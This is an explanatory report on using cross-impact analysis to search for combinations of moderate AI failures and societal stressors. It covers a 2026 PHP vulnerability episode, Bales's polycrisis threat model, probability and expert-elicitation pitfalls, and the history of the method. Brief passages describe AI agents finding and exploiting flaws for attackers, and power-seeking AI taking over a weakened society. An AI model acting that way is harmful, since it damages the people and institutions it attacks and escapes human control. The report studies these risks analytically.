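# Cross-Impact Analysis for Combinations of Moderate AI Failures and Societal Stressors

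## How modest AI failures could combine into a disaster, and why combinations are hard to search

Cross-impact analysis is a family of methods from futures studies, the systematic study of what may happen over years or decades. Experts judge how each possible development would affect each of the others, and a calculation then shows which combinations are mutually consistent. The methods date from the late 1960s. Some researchers now apply them to the concern that several AI failures, none of them ruinous, could combine with existing strains on society and cause far more harm than each failure would alone. A *moderate AI failure* is harm from AI that society could absorb if it came alone, such as a wave of AI-assisted fraud. A *societal stressor* is a lasting strain that weakens society's ability to cope, such as low public trust or an overloaded government. A *joint outcome* is what results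 when several such developments happen together.

### Software flaws in the autumn of 2026

A mild instance of such a combination occurred in October and November 2026. It involved PHP, a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, saw no way to exploit them, and left them unfixed. In 2026 a security team called Calif, working with AI tools, turned those bugs into working attacks on more than two-thirds of the web. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains the language, spent months quietly getting fixes to the largest web hosts, then released them to everyone else on October 21.

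That day, owners began taking their websites offline. Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, reported that dozens of government agencies had issued urgent warnings and that people had already written attack tools with the help of AI. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took supporting services offline until it could patch them safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026). Banks in Japan also went offline.

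No catastrophe followed. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by October 22 the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. A week later, one security firm had seen at least six successful attacks, and another alleged that a Chinese group had broken into servers affiliated with the US government, according to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). Whittaker, who had expected mass break-ins, attributes their absence to the secrecy before the release, which largely held, the difficulty of exploiting the two flaws, and luck.

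Meanwhile, attackers were getting cheaper help from AI. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers take software built for authorised security testing, connect it to a cheap open model, and let it look for ways in. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports an example from an analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike. An attacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked the model for a way in, with hardly any further instruction, and after 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw. The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

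The number of people available to fix flaws did not grow with the number of flaws. The PHP Foundation said its bug reports were rising while its number of contributors stayed about the same. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports a figure from the NCSC's chief that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. The rush to patch flaws that AI had identified also appears to have contributed to outages in the US, according to Johnson.

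The cheap attacking agents were a moderate AI failure, the thinly staffed upkeep of shared software was a societal stressor, and the outages were a joint outcome, though a small one. Nobody knows how much the combination contributed. A flaw this severe in software this common might have caused the same outages without AI attackers, and nobody has tried to separate the effect of the flaw from the effect of the attackers.

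### Bales's argument

The autumn ended mildly in large part because the people who had to respond were still able to. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) describes how AI might take that ability away. He uses *threat model* for a systematic assessment of one route by which AI could lead to catastrophe, and *polycrisis* for several crises entangled so that together they do more harm than they would separately. He defines catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as in extinction or a permanent worldwide dictatorship, so a disastrous decade followed by recovery would not count.

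He splits the model into three claims, which he writes in capitals.

HARMS is the claim that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, which Bales calls harm factors. His list covers cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, falling wages and lost jobs, and the concentration of wealth and power. Not all of them need to happen, but they must be factors that it is "natural and useful" to treat separately. Otherwise, Bales notes, one could split disinformation into Monday's and Tuesday's and have as many factors as one liked. The same problem arises in a cross-impact table if AI-assisted fraud is listed twice under two names, because its influence on everything else then counts double. Bales finished the paper in February 2025, when he could still call the hacking abilities of language models rudimentary. Harm from cyberattacks was a forecast then, but the NCSC's statement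 21 months later reported it as observed.

INTERACTION is the claim that the harms together will be much worse than the sum of the harms apart. If *H* stands for the amount of harm, then for two factors A and B

*H*(A and B) is much greater than *H*(A) + *H*(B).

As an invented example, if a fraud wave alone would do a country 2 units of harm and a long hospital outage alone would do 3, the claim requires a total well above 5 when they coincide. A large sum of the separate harms would not be enough.

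CATASTROPHE is the claim that the total, including interactions, will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Bales sketches three routes and calls each speculative. Power could become extremely concentrated and stay that way. Societies could hand most decisions to AI systems that compete for narrow interests or pursue measurable proxies for welfare, such as GDP. Or power-seeking AI systems could take over, which he thinks is easier to imagine in a society already in disarray than in a functioning one.

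The argument depends mainly on INTERACTION, and Bales considers two ways to support it. One is to examine pairs of harms. For instance, AI-enabled hacking might make it harder to control the knowledge needed for AI-developed weapons, and the alienation that comes with inequality might make people more likely to believe disinformation. He sees value in this approach but prefers a more general mechanism, in which some harms weaken society's capacity to respond to challenges of any kind, so every other harm does more damage. He describes four ways this could happen.

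*The social contract frays.* Here Bales draws on historical work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. Rising inequality pushes more people to compete for elite positions, to escape relative poverty and to get a share of power. Many fail and conclude that the current system has no place for them. Popular resentment gives them followers. The resulting conflict can range from chronic unrest to coup attempts, and a government struggling to survive gets less done elsewhere.

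*Capacity runs out.* Each harm uses up money, staff and attention that could have gone to dealing with another. Bales gives the example of Covid in the UK, which at its peaks left the health system with little capacity for anything else. A long run of disasters also wears people down, so that they stop using the resources they still have.

*The people with power feel less of the harm.* If AI makes the rich richer, they can pay to avoid much of the damage. A public hospital closing matters less to someone who can use a private one. The rich then know less about the harm and have less reason to act on it.

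*People struggle to agree on what is happening.* Disinformation gives people false beliefs and makes them distrust reliable sources, and rapid change makes it hard to stay informed even without disinformation. As a result, a society struggles to agree on what its problems are, and even more on how to solve them.

The evidence for these four is uneven. Exhaustion has a recent, well-documented precedent in Covid, and it is also the one with a visible counterpart in autumn 2026, where a flat number of PHP contributors face a growing number of reports. The account of the social contract relies on theories of history that, as Bales notes, differ in many details. For elite insulation, he cites an argument about the collapse of past societies, which is suggestive at best for a country with elections and a press.

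The four can also reinforce one another. In Bales's example, disinformation disrupts society, which raises unemployment. Unemployment alienates people, and alienation makes them more susceptible to disinformation. Such loops worry him most when each cycle adds nearly as much harm as the one before.

His mechanism implies that a cross-impact table of harms would have one highly connected entry, society's capacity to respond. Many harms would reduce that capacity, and its decline would make nearly all of them worse. An analyst who left capacity out of the table could judge every pair of harms correctly and still miss the danger.

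### What Bales assumes and leaves unproved

Bales's argument is conditional on three assumptions that he does not defend: over the coming decades, no single actor will dominate the world, change will stay slow enough for humans with AI tools to keep up, and nobody will build AI agents with insatiable goals, such as one that would conquer the planet to make more paperclips. He also assumes that AI keeps improving and spreads through the economy and the military. The first three assumptions mostly rule out the standard disaster scenarios, so any disaster has to come from the harms he discusses. They constrain only the starting point, which is why extreme concentration of power can still be one of his outcomes.

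He aims to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve attention, not that it is inevitable or even more likely than not. He compares this to NASA's mission planning, in which engineers study plausible failures without first having to prove that one will occur. This approach is reasonable, but it means that the paper gives no probabilities and does not rank combinations.

In a footnote, he also gives the best objection to his own claim, which is that harms can reduce one another. For example, dramatic AI accidents might lead to careful regulation that limits other harms from AI. Bales grants that a full map would have to include such effects, but he is studying cases that go badly wrong, and he expects the aggravating effects to dominate in those cases.

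That expectation follows from his choice to look only at futures that end terribly. Interactions in those futures will be mostly bad, but this doesn't show how often interactions are bad in general. Autumn 2026 had both good and bad ones. The same AI tools that produced a glut of exploitable flaws also produced a glut of repairs, and Johnson cites Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, who likens the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage and also clears the brush. The net effect depends on the size and timing of the harms and benefits, which Bales does not estimate. Any method for exploring combinations therefore needs to let one development weaken another, because a table that includes only aggravating effects will point to disaster whatever the world is like.

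The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh gives a related account in *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025). She distinguishes *decisive* risk, in which a sudden event such as a takeover by superintelligent AI causes the catastrophe, from *accumulative* risk, in which smaller disruptions erode the resilience of society's systems until a further shock brings them down. Bales considers the two papers complementary. He writes that Kasirzadeh starts with fairly abstract systems analysis and then illustrates it with a knowingly speculative picture of the world in 2040, while he works between those two levels, describing general mechanisms concretely. Neither paper offers a procedure for deciding which combinations to worry about.

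### The size of the search

The number of combinations is the difficulty. Take ten factors (public trust, the level of AI-assisted fraud, the state of government finances and so on) and let each take one of five values, from very good to very bad. Choosing one value for every factor gives a complete picture of a possible future, and there are

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 9,765,625

such pictures. At one minute each, day and night, reading them would take more than 18 years. An eleventh factor would make it more than 90. Most scenario studies write up between four and eight.

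The raw count overstates the problem, because huge numbers of those futures are near-duplicates and many are absurd, with public trust at its highest and fraud, unrest and unemployment all at their worst. But researchers usually decide which futures to discard by keeping the stories that seem coherent to them, so they drop combinations that nobody finds natural.

Cross-impact analysis replaces the reading with a table. Each factor is a *descriptor*, each value it can take is a *state*, and a *scenario* is a combination with one state for every descriptor. The *cross-impact matrix* lists all the descriptors down the side and again along the top, and in each cell an expert enters a judgement about one influence only: if AI-assisted fraud is very high, how does that affect the chance that public trust is low? A calculation then works through the whole table and picks out the scenarios that fit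 the judgements. In the older versions the entries are probabilities, or adjustments to probabilities, while in cross-impact balance (CIB) they are scores for how strongly one state pushes towards another. The experts never have to imagine a complete future. They answer many small questions, and the number of those grows much more slowly than the number of scenarios:

| Descriptors, five states each | Scenarios | Judgements on pairs of states |
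|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 500 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 2,250 |
| 15 | about 30.5 billion | 5,250 |

Filling in the table takes more work than reading the scenarios when there are only two descriptors, but far less when there are ten. Even so, 2,250 judgements is a lot to ask of a panel, so practitioners usually reduce the number of states. The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, used the approach for a model of eleven global systems in 2040.

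This saving comes from recording only pairs, so the table misses any effect that appears only when three or more events combine. For example, suppose a hospital can run on mains power, a generator or batteries. Any two of these can fail without harming a patient, so an expert who considers them two at a time would correctly record no danger, but losing all three is fatal. If the worst joint outcomes of AI failures have this form, a matrix of pairs will not find them unless someone adds a descriptor for the resource that runs out. That resource is the remaining power supply in the hospital example, and in Bales's case it would be society's capacity to respond.

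### Probabilities and experts

Three terms from probability recur throughout the subject, and a commuter's diary can illustrate them. Over 100 working days, it rained on 30, the train was late on 20, and both happened on 15.

The *marginal probability* of an event is its chance taken alone: 30% for rain and 20% for a late train. The *joint probability* is the chance that both happen, here 15%. The *conditional probability* is the chance of one event given that the other has happened. Of the 30 rainy days, 15 had a late train, so the chance of a late train given rain is 15/30, or 50%. In symbols,

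P(late | rain) = P(late and rain) / P(rain) = 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5.

If rain had no bearing on trains, the joint probability would be the product of the marginals, 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. In the diary it is 0.15, two and a half times as much. Someone who assessed the two risks separately and multiplied them would underestimate the joint probability by that factor. This error is the probabilistic version of the worry about AI failures and social strains. It concerns how often they coincide, whereas Bales's INTERACTION concerns how much worse the harm is when they do. These are separate quantities, and a model can estimate one accurately and not the other.

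Conditional probabilities also have a direction. Of the 20 days with a late train, 15 were rainy, so the chance of rain given a late train is 75%, even though late trains do not cause rain. An expert who fills in a matrix has to distinguish correlation from causation, which is harder for unemployment and distrust than for rain and late trains.

An expert's probability estimates must also be consistent with one another. Suppose an expert puts the chance of rain at 30%, of a late train given rain at 50%, and of a late train overall at 10%. The first two estimates imply that it rains and the train is late on 15% of days, which is impossible if the train is late on only 10% of days. People often give estimates that seem sensible individually but conflict in this way, so the developers of cross-impact methods have had to decide whether to ask the expert to revise the estimates, adjust them automatically,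 or avoid probabilities altogether.

Even consistent answers would leave gaps. A complete description of ten events that each either happen or do not needs 1,023 separate probabilities, and the ten marginals and 45 joint probabilities of pairs supply only 55. Whoever designs the calculation has to fill in the rest by assumption.

A commuter can keep a diary of rain and late trains, but there is no such record for a collapse of public trust during an AI-driven crime wave. The numbers therefore have to come from *expert elicitation*, the collection of judgements or probabilities from specialists by a fixed procedure. In the commuter's case, one might ask five train dispatchers, separately and in the same words, how many of the next 100 rainy mornings will bring a late train. If they answer 40, 45, 50, 55 and 90, the average is 56 and the median is 50, so the result depends on how the answers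 are combined. A good procedure would also ask the fifth dispatcher to explain the answer of 90, since that dispatcher may know about a flooded tunnel or may have found the question unclear, and averaging would hide which.

### Three questions for every case

A calculation that reduces thousands of judgements to a short list of dangerous combinations looks impressive whether or not it has found anything. To test these methods fairly, this report asks the same three questions about nine uses of them, from experiments in 1968 to matrices that language models filled in during 2026.

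A search is more useful when it returns a combination that the team had not thought of, or had dismissed, and that still makes sense when they trace it back through the cross-impact table. If a team already believes that fraud and distrust will bring down a government, enters strong links between them, and gets that scenario back, the result only documents their belief. That can still be useful, for instance by exposing the belief to critics.

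An interaction in a cross-impact analysis may be judged or assumed. It is judged if someone with relevant knowledge considered that particular pair of developments and was free to answer that there was no effect, or that one would weaken the other. It is assumed if it is built into the design, as when a modeller decides beforehand that any two crises at once do more harm than the sum of their separate harms. The output may look the same either way, but only a judged interaction gives any reason to believe that the developments interact, because an assumed one takes this as its starting point.

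The strongest check on a cross-impact forecast is to wait and compare it with what happens. Researchers can also run the method on a past period whose outcome they know, or give the same questions to a second panel and see whether it produces the same scenarios. Changing some of the matrix entries to see whether the result holds takes less work but shows less, because a stable result can still be wrong. For a disaster that has never happened, the strongest check is unavailable unless the disaster occurs.

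## The first experiments: Gordon, Helmer and Hayward, 1966 to 1968

Cross-impact analysis began with *Future*, a game that the forecasters Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer designed in the mid-1960s for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company. Kaiser gave away many thousands of copies as a promotion. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls that the method grew out of the question of whether people could base forecasts on their perceptions of how future events may interact.

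Each card named a future event and its probability, which the two designers had estimated largely from their own judgement. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to find out whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the probabilities of other events. Event 12, for instance, became 10 per cent more likely and event 53 became 15 per cent less likely. At the end, players had one stack of events that had happened and another of events that had not. Players could also invest in an event they wanted to bring about, and sometimes the best move was to invest in another event that would make it more likely.

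The game was a response to a complaint about the Delphi method, an older technique that Helmer had helped to develop. In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers a questionnaire anonymously, sees the group's answers and then revises its own. The result is a separate forecast for each event. *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid* (Schindler, 1979) describes cross-impact analysis as a partial response to critics of Delphi. The developers of cross-impact analysis held that most events are connected and that people can judge the connections.

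### The procedure

Gordon and Hayward programmed the approach at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1968. The procedure had seven steps.

1. The analysts list events that might happen by some future year, using published literature, interviews and their own ideas.
2. They give each event an initial probability and a date.
3. For each pair, they suppose that one event has happened and score its effect on the other, from −10 (strongly discourages it) to +10 (strongly encourages it). They then do the same in the other direction.
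4. The computer picks an event at random and draws a random number to decide whether it happens. An event with a probability of 30% happens in about 30% of such draws.
5. If the event happens, the computer adjusts the probabilities of all the events it has not yet decided. If the event does not happen, the computer leaves them alone.
6. The computer repeats steps 4 and 5 until it has decided every event. This is one play, and it produces one scenario.
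7. After many plays, the computer counts how often each event happened. That share is the event's final probability, which the analysts compare with the initial one.

There was one exception to the random order. Where one event obviously had to come before another, the program decided the earlier one first.

Step 5 needs a formula. Gordon and Hayward assumed that an impossible event stays impossible whatever else happens, that a certain event stays certain, and that an event at the very end of the forecast period comes too late to affect anything. They also assumed that the effect grows in proportion to the score and to the time remaining. With a quadratic equation, these assumptions give

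P′ = P + s × (T − t)/T × P × (1 − P)

where P is the probability of the affected event before the adjustment, P′ is its probability afterwards, s is the score divided by ten, T is the length of the forecast period, and t is the time at which the first event happens. (Schindler writes the equation in another form and attaches the signs the wrong way round, so that an encouraging event would lower the probability.)

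As an invented example, take a ten-year forecast for a city. Event A, a ban on private cars in the centre, has a probability of 60%, and event B, a fast underground line, has 20%. The analysts score the effect of A on B at +5. In one play the ban happens in year 2, so

P′ = 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.264.

When the computer comes to the underground line, it uses 26.4% instead of 20%. With a score of −5 it would have used 13.6%.

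The formula can't move a probability very far. Even a score of +10 and an immediate ban would raise the line's chance only from 20% to 36%, a limit that the forecaster Selwyn Enzer pointed out a few years later. The formula can add at most P × (1 − P), which is always smaller than P, so no single event can double the probability of another. An event with a 1% chance can reach 1.99% at most. This is a serious flaw in a tool for finding dangerous joint outcomes, because the most worrying event may be one that is very unlikely alone but probable once something else has gone wrong. The formula can't represent such a case, whatever the experts believe. Gordon and Hayward chose the quadratic form because it was convenient and seemed intuitively right, and they suggested that others try alternatives.

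### Two test runs

Gordon and Hayward tried the program on a past decision, the American deployment of the Minuteman nuclear missile, and on the future of transport, given new technology and changing social attitudes. They supplied the estimates themselves, and the computer ran the matrix 1,000 times. Fast underground trains gained the most probability of the future modes of transport, so they concluded that changing customer preferences, social customs and innovations might favour these trains. They also tested policies by raising the initial probability of an event that a government might fund and running the program again.

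Schindler called the explanation of the trains' gain an elaborate way of restating that the probability had shifted. The computer did produce something new, in the sense that the gain was not an entry in the matrix. But Enzer later showed that an analyst can identify the events most responsive to others before running any simulation, by adding up the scores in each column. A large gain is therefore unsurprising for an event with many positive scores in its column.

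Neither run tested the method's accuracy. The outcome of the Minuteman decision was already known, and people who know an outcome can hardly keep it from influencing the probabilities they estimate. The transport run produced a ranking of gains, which is hard to compare with later events.

It was also unclear whether the initial probabilities already allowed for the effects of other events. In the city example, suppose the car ban's effect on the underground line has a score of +10, the ban would come at once, and the line has no effect on the ban. In half of the plays the computer decides the ban first, and the line then happens in 0.6 × 36% + 0.4 × 20% = 29.6% of cases. In the other half it decides the line first, at 20%, so the final probability is the average, 24.8%. If the analysts' 20% was their estimate for a city with no ban, the rise is meaningful. If it already allowed for the likely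 ban, the program has counted the ban's effect twice.

Gordon (1994) describes both readings of the initial probabilities. In some studies, the experts judge each event as if none of the others had happened. In the approach he calls more elegant, they consider the whole set of events from the start. A difference between initial and final probabilities then comes from inconsistent judgements or from interactions among three or more events, which the matrix leaves out. Gordon and Hayward's program made the ambiguity worse because it adjusted probabilities only when an event occurred, so an encouraging event's failure to occur never lowered the probability of the event it encouraged.

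### When the answers contradict one another

Later versions replaced the scores by asking judges directly for the probability of B if A happens. This is easier to interpret, but the probabilities a judge has already given for A and B limit which answers are consistent. If the car ban (A) happens in 60 of 100 possible futures for the city and the underground line (B) in 20, then at most 20 of the 60 futures with a ban also have the line, so the probability of B given A cannot exceed one third. A judge who answers one half is saying that 30 futures have both, after saying that only 20 have the line.

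The general rule sets a lower limit too:

(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(A) ≤ P(B | A) ≤ P(B) / P(A).

When a limit falls below 0 or above 1, 0 or 1 applies instead. In Gordon's example, one event has a probability of 60% and the other 50%. Both must occur in at least 10 of 100 futures, so the probability of the second given the first must lie between 17% and 83%. The 1968 scores had the same problem, but it was harder to see. The strongest score raises the underground line to 36%, which is more than one third.

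Two answers can also be within these limits and still conflict with each other. Gordon illustrates the method with a matrix for the chemical industry, in which a sixfold expansion in the use of plastics has a probability of 15% and more government intervention in innovation has a probability of 20%. If plastics expand, the probability of intervention rises to 30%, because the public demands protection from pollution. If intervention comes, the probability that plastics expand falls to 10%. In 1,000 futures, the first answer implies that both events happen in 45 (30% of 150), while the second implies 20 (10% of 200). As ordinary conditional probabilities, the two answers can't both be right. If one event makes a second more likely, learning that the second has happened must also make the first more likely.

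Gordon's pair of answers does make sense as a description of cause and effect, though, because growth provokes regulation and regulation restrains growth. Bales's example of AI accidents that lead to careful regulation has the same structure. Analysts who treat the entries as ordinary conditional probabilities have to reject or alter answers like these, even though the answers describe one of the main ways a society limits harm.

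Jackson and Lawton (1976), in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, set out the requirements for an admissible set of probabilities, meaning one that obeys the laws of probability. Schindler cites their observation that once the judges have filled in half of the matrix, those laws determine the other half. In Gordon's example, the 30% fixes the probability of plastics given intervention at 22.5%, so there was no need to ask for it. Probabilities can also be consistent for every pair of events but inadmissible as a set. For example, judges could give three events a probability of 50% each and say that no two can happen together. Any two of the events would fit into 100 futures, but all three would need 150.

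Jackson and Lawton, who also had misgivings about current practice, gave bounds on the chance that several events all happen, or all fail to happen, which could replace the random simulation. In the city example, the two initial probabilities alone imply that the ban and the line both happen in between 0% and 20% of futures. The simulation gives a single figure within such a range only because it adds assumptions, such as the random order of events and the quadratic formula.

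### Four repairs

Enzer (1970), in *Delphi and Cross-Impact Techniques*, combined the two methods, so a panel now chose the events and judged the impacts, and the spread of its answers showed where the experts disagreed. He also replaced the quadratic formula with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If a judge says that the car ban would raise the underground line from 20% to one third, the odds go from 0.25 to 0.5, so the ban doubles them. The program doubles the odds whenever the ban comes first, even if another event has already changed them, so a line that had reached 50% would go to 67%. Odds remove the quadratic formula's ceiling, since a factor of 20 takes an event from 20% to 83%. Enzer also let an event that fails to happen affect the others. When answers conflicted, his program made the smallest correction that restored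 consistency, so the judge who said one half would find one third in the matrix. This rule assumes that the mistake was in the link between the events and not in the initial probabilities, so it weakens a judge's estimate of a strong interaction even if the real error was the initial 20%.

Murray Turoff took almost the opposite view in 1972. He assumed that each judge's answers were consistent with that judge's own picture of the future, so he saw no need to correct them. The judge estimated the probability of each event, then estimated it again supposing that another event was certain to happen or certain not to. Turoff's program calculated the strength of each link from the change in the logarithm of the odds, and it gave each event an extra term for influences that nobody had listed. The judge then revised the answers until the model behaved as expected. To produce a scenario, the program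 took the event whose probability was nearest to 0 or 1, fixed it as happening or not happening, adjusted the remaining probabilities and repeated. Schindler objects that nothing justifies fixing events in that order or treating the result as the only scenario. The rule is especially unhelpful in a search for disasters, because an event with a 2% probability is among the first that the program rules out. It appears in a scenario only if the analyst deliberately changes the starting figures.

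In 1974 Duperrin and Godet introduced SMIC-74, which assigns probabilities to whole scenarios. Six events, each of which may or may not happen, produce 64 possible scenarios. Experts estimate the probability of each event, both overall and depending on whether each other event happens. A computer then looks for 64 scenario probabilities that are never negative, add up to 1 and minimize the sum of squared differences from the experts' answers. The analyst gets a corrected set of judgements and a ranked list of scenarios. The ranking is uncertain because judgements about single events and pairs provide only 21 of the 63 independent values needed to determine the scenario probabilities. Mitchell and Tydeman pointed out that a very large number of different sets of scenario probabilities can fit the answers equally well.

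Mitchell and Tydeman published their own version in 1978. They had found that conditional questions often confused people, who tended to read them in order of time, as "if A happens first, will B follow?" So they asked about the order directly. Each pair of events has eight possible outcomes, such as A followed by B, B followed by A, or A happening and B then failing to happen. The judge answers four questions about what follows what, and a fifth about which event probably came first if both happened. The computer derives the eight probabilities from these answers, and the ordinary conditional probabilities from those eight. Gordon's two answers about plastics and regulation can both be correct under this scheme, since each describes a different order of events. The scheme requires more questions, however. Ten events have 45 pairs, which means 225 questions about pairs, compared with 90 in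 the older method. Judges who find the questions about non-occurrence too hard can leave them out, but the approximation that replaces them can be off by 10 to 20% for strongly linked events, where a study of combinations most needs accuracy. Schindler chose this version for his trial because it made the questions clearer and ranked the scenarios.

### Can people supply the numbers?

All these versions need people who can judge conditional probabilities well. Swain, Halverson and colleagues note in *Markov Formulation of Cross-Impact Analysis* that practitioners generally assume people estimate conditional probabilities more accurately than marginal ones. Gordon wrote in 1994 that this assumption was unproved. He also warned that a matrix of 40 events requires 1,560 judgements, so "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high".

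Several experiments are relevant to the assumption. Pollatsek, Well and colleagues (1987), in *Understanding conditional probabilities*, gave people pairs of events and asked whether the probability of A given B was larger than, smaller than, or the same as the probability of B given A. When the two probabilities differed, between 25% and 80% of answers were correct, depending on the events. Guessing among the three options would give 33%, so people did worse than chance on the hardest pairs.

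Moskowitz and Sarin (1983), in *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, collected people's estimates of conditional probabilities in several controlled settings and found that they frequently broke the rules such probabilities must satisfy. Moskowitz and Wallenius (1984), in *Conditional Versus Joint Probability Assessments*, tested joint probabilities as well and found frequent violations in both. Consistency depended partly on whether people were reasoning from cause to effect or from effect to cause, and partly on whether one event made the other more or less likely.

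Both papers also tested a simple aid, a table of joint probabilities, and it significantly reduced the number of inconsistent answers. For the city, the judge would fill in the four empty cells:

| | Underground line | No line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ban | | | 60 |
| No ban | | | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A judge who writes 30 in the first cell implies that half of the futures with a ban have a line. The judge then has to write −10 in the cell below and sees the mistake at once.

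Moskowitz and Sarin also concluded that analysts need to ask only about single events and pairs, because those answers leave little room for the probabilities of larger combinations to vary. This conclusion is less reassuring for rare disasters. Suppose three events each have a 10% chance and each pair occurs together in 1% of futures. All three could occur together in anywhere from 0% to 1% of futures.

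In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) tested whether more consistent probabilities make better forecasts. They asked 36 students for short-term forecasts of real events, such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar within two months. They then compared the students' direct forecasts of compound events with forecasts calculated from the same students' marginal and conditional probabilities. They measured calibration. For example, the events that a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and students whose probabilities were more consistent were not noticeably better forecasters. Of the 36 students, 29 were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds,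 so analysts who want odds for Enzer's method should ask for probabilities and convert them.

This is direct evidence against the assumption behind cross-impact analysis, though it comes from a small group of untrained students. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments with the opposite result. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, some directly and some by estimating conditional probabilities involving a related event, and the second method was more reliable and more accurate. General knowledge may be an easier test than forecasting, because a related fact can help someone remember an answer, but a future event, such as a fall in a currency, can't be remembered.

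Asking people directly for joint probabilities can also lead to errors. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people for the chance that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half consistently kept their estimate at or below the chance of the least likely event, and as a group they greatly overestimated the chance of all three. Breaking the question into parts and combining the answers correctly at least prevents that error.

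Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, review this research and list cross-impact analysis among the methods that depend on it. They warn that if the simple probabilities are biased, combining them magnifies the bias. Expertise doesn't reliably solve the problem. Doctors, for example, have confused the chance of a positive breast X-ray given cancer with related probabilities. American weather forecasters, by contrast, are very well calibrated, which Wright, Bolger and Rowe attribute to plentiful data, long practice in stating probabilities and prompt feedback. An expert on a possible breakdown of public trust in the 2030s has no such feedback. For events that far off, the review recommends making the judgements consistent, since the analyst can't check whether they are valid. The 1988 experiment gives little reason to think that this will also make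 them accurate.

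## Forecasts made with the method in the 1970s and how they turned out

The target dates of the 1970s forecasts have passed, but most of the forecasts are hard to check. Most of the work was for governments or paying clients, and the published summaries describe the procedure at length but barely describe the forecasts. Nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of cross-impact forecasts with actual events, or with what the same experts would have forecast without a matrix. One study, on offshore oil, is public in enough detail to check, and two others can be partly checked.

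### Rhodesia

In 1973 the CIA's director, William Colby, told the agency to experiment with unfamiliar ways of analysing politics. Heuer ran the agency's Methods and Forecasting Division, which first tried cross-impact analysis on Rhodesia, where Ian Smith's white minority government was fighting two guerrilla movements (Heuer 1978, *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs*). As usual, specialists supplied the events and the estimates. The agency's Rhodesia analysts liked the technique very much, and Heuer thought it showed considerable promise.

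His summary names no events, probabilities or leading scenarios. The study itself was by Frank Moritz, who presented it at a conference in March 1977. It became a chapter of *Quantitative Approaches To Political Intelligence*, edited by Heuer (1979), and anyone checking the forecast against what happened would have to start with that chapter.

In September 1976 Smith accepted, under pressure from Henry Kissinger, a British plan for majority rule within two years. Time warned that the war might well go on anyway, and it did. In March 1978 Smith signed a settlement with three black leaders. The Heritage Foundation's *Rhodesia in Transition* reports that Robert Mugabe and Joshua Nkomo, who led the guerrillas, refused to support it because they thought it preserved white control. The war ended in December 1979 with an agreement negotiated in London, and Mugabe won the election that followed.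 A useful matrix in early 1977 would have listed a settlement without the guerrillas and a continuing war as separate events, with a strong link between them.

US intelligence agencies issued a conventional estimate for Rhodesia, the CIA's *Rhodesia-Looking Ahead*, in January 1977, at about the same time as the cross-impact forecast. They returned to it that summer to refine their figures on guerrilla strength and economic pressure. By then the British cabinet had refused to back its foreign secretary's ideas for an interim regime, and Smith had called elections and resumed work on his own settlement. No one appears to have compared the two forecasts.

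The CIA knew how to test forecasting methods. Its journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, published a comparison of conventional warning methods with Bayesian ones, which revise probabilities as evidence comes in, for the Sino-Soviet border dispute (Vol. 16, No. 2). Heuer's division asked experts to rate political groups in Thailand, Argentina and Ethiopia every month for six months, to see whether a model of political violence could predict changes. Heuer reports mixed results. For cross-impact analysis, he reports only how the analysts received it.

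### Offshore oil to 1990

The French consultancy SEMA used SMIC-74, the version that assigns probabilities to whole scenarios, in a study of offshore oil for several industrial clients. SEMA's *Prospective et aide à la décision* describes the study in detail. (The archive dates this brochure to 2009, but its list of projects stops in 1979.) Several dozen experts from governments, banks, oil companies, international organisations and universities judged six hypotheses about the years 1975 to 1990. For each expert, only about fifteen of the 64 possible combinations had a probability above zero. SEMA averaged the results and developed a reference scenario, which had the highest average probability, and two contrasting scenarios.

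| Hypothesis | Reference | "American" | "Southern" | What happened by 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US keeps its world leadership | yes | yes | no | yes |
| OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, stays united | yes | no | yes | it survived, but its members undercut one another |
| The major oil companies keep their power | yes | yes | no | they lost many of their concessions but stayed very large |
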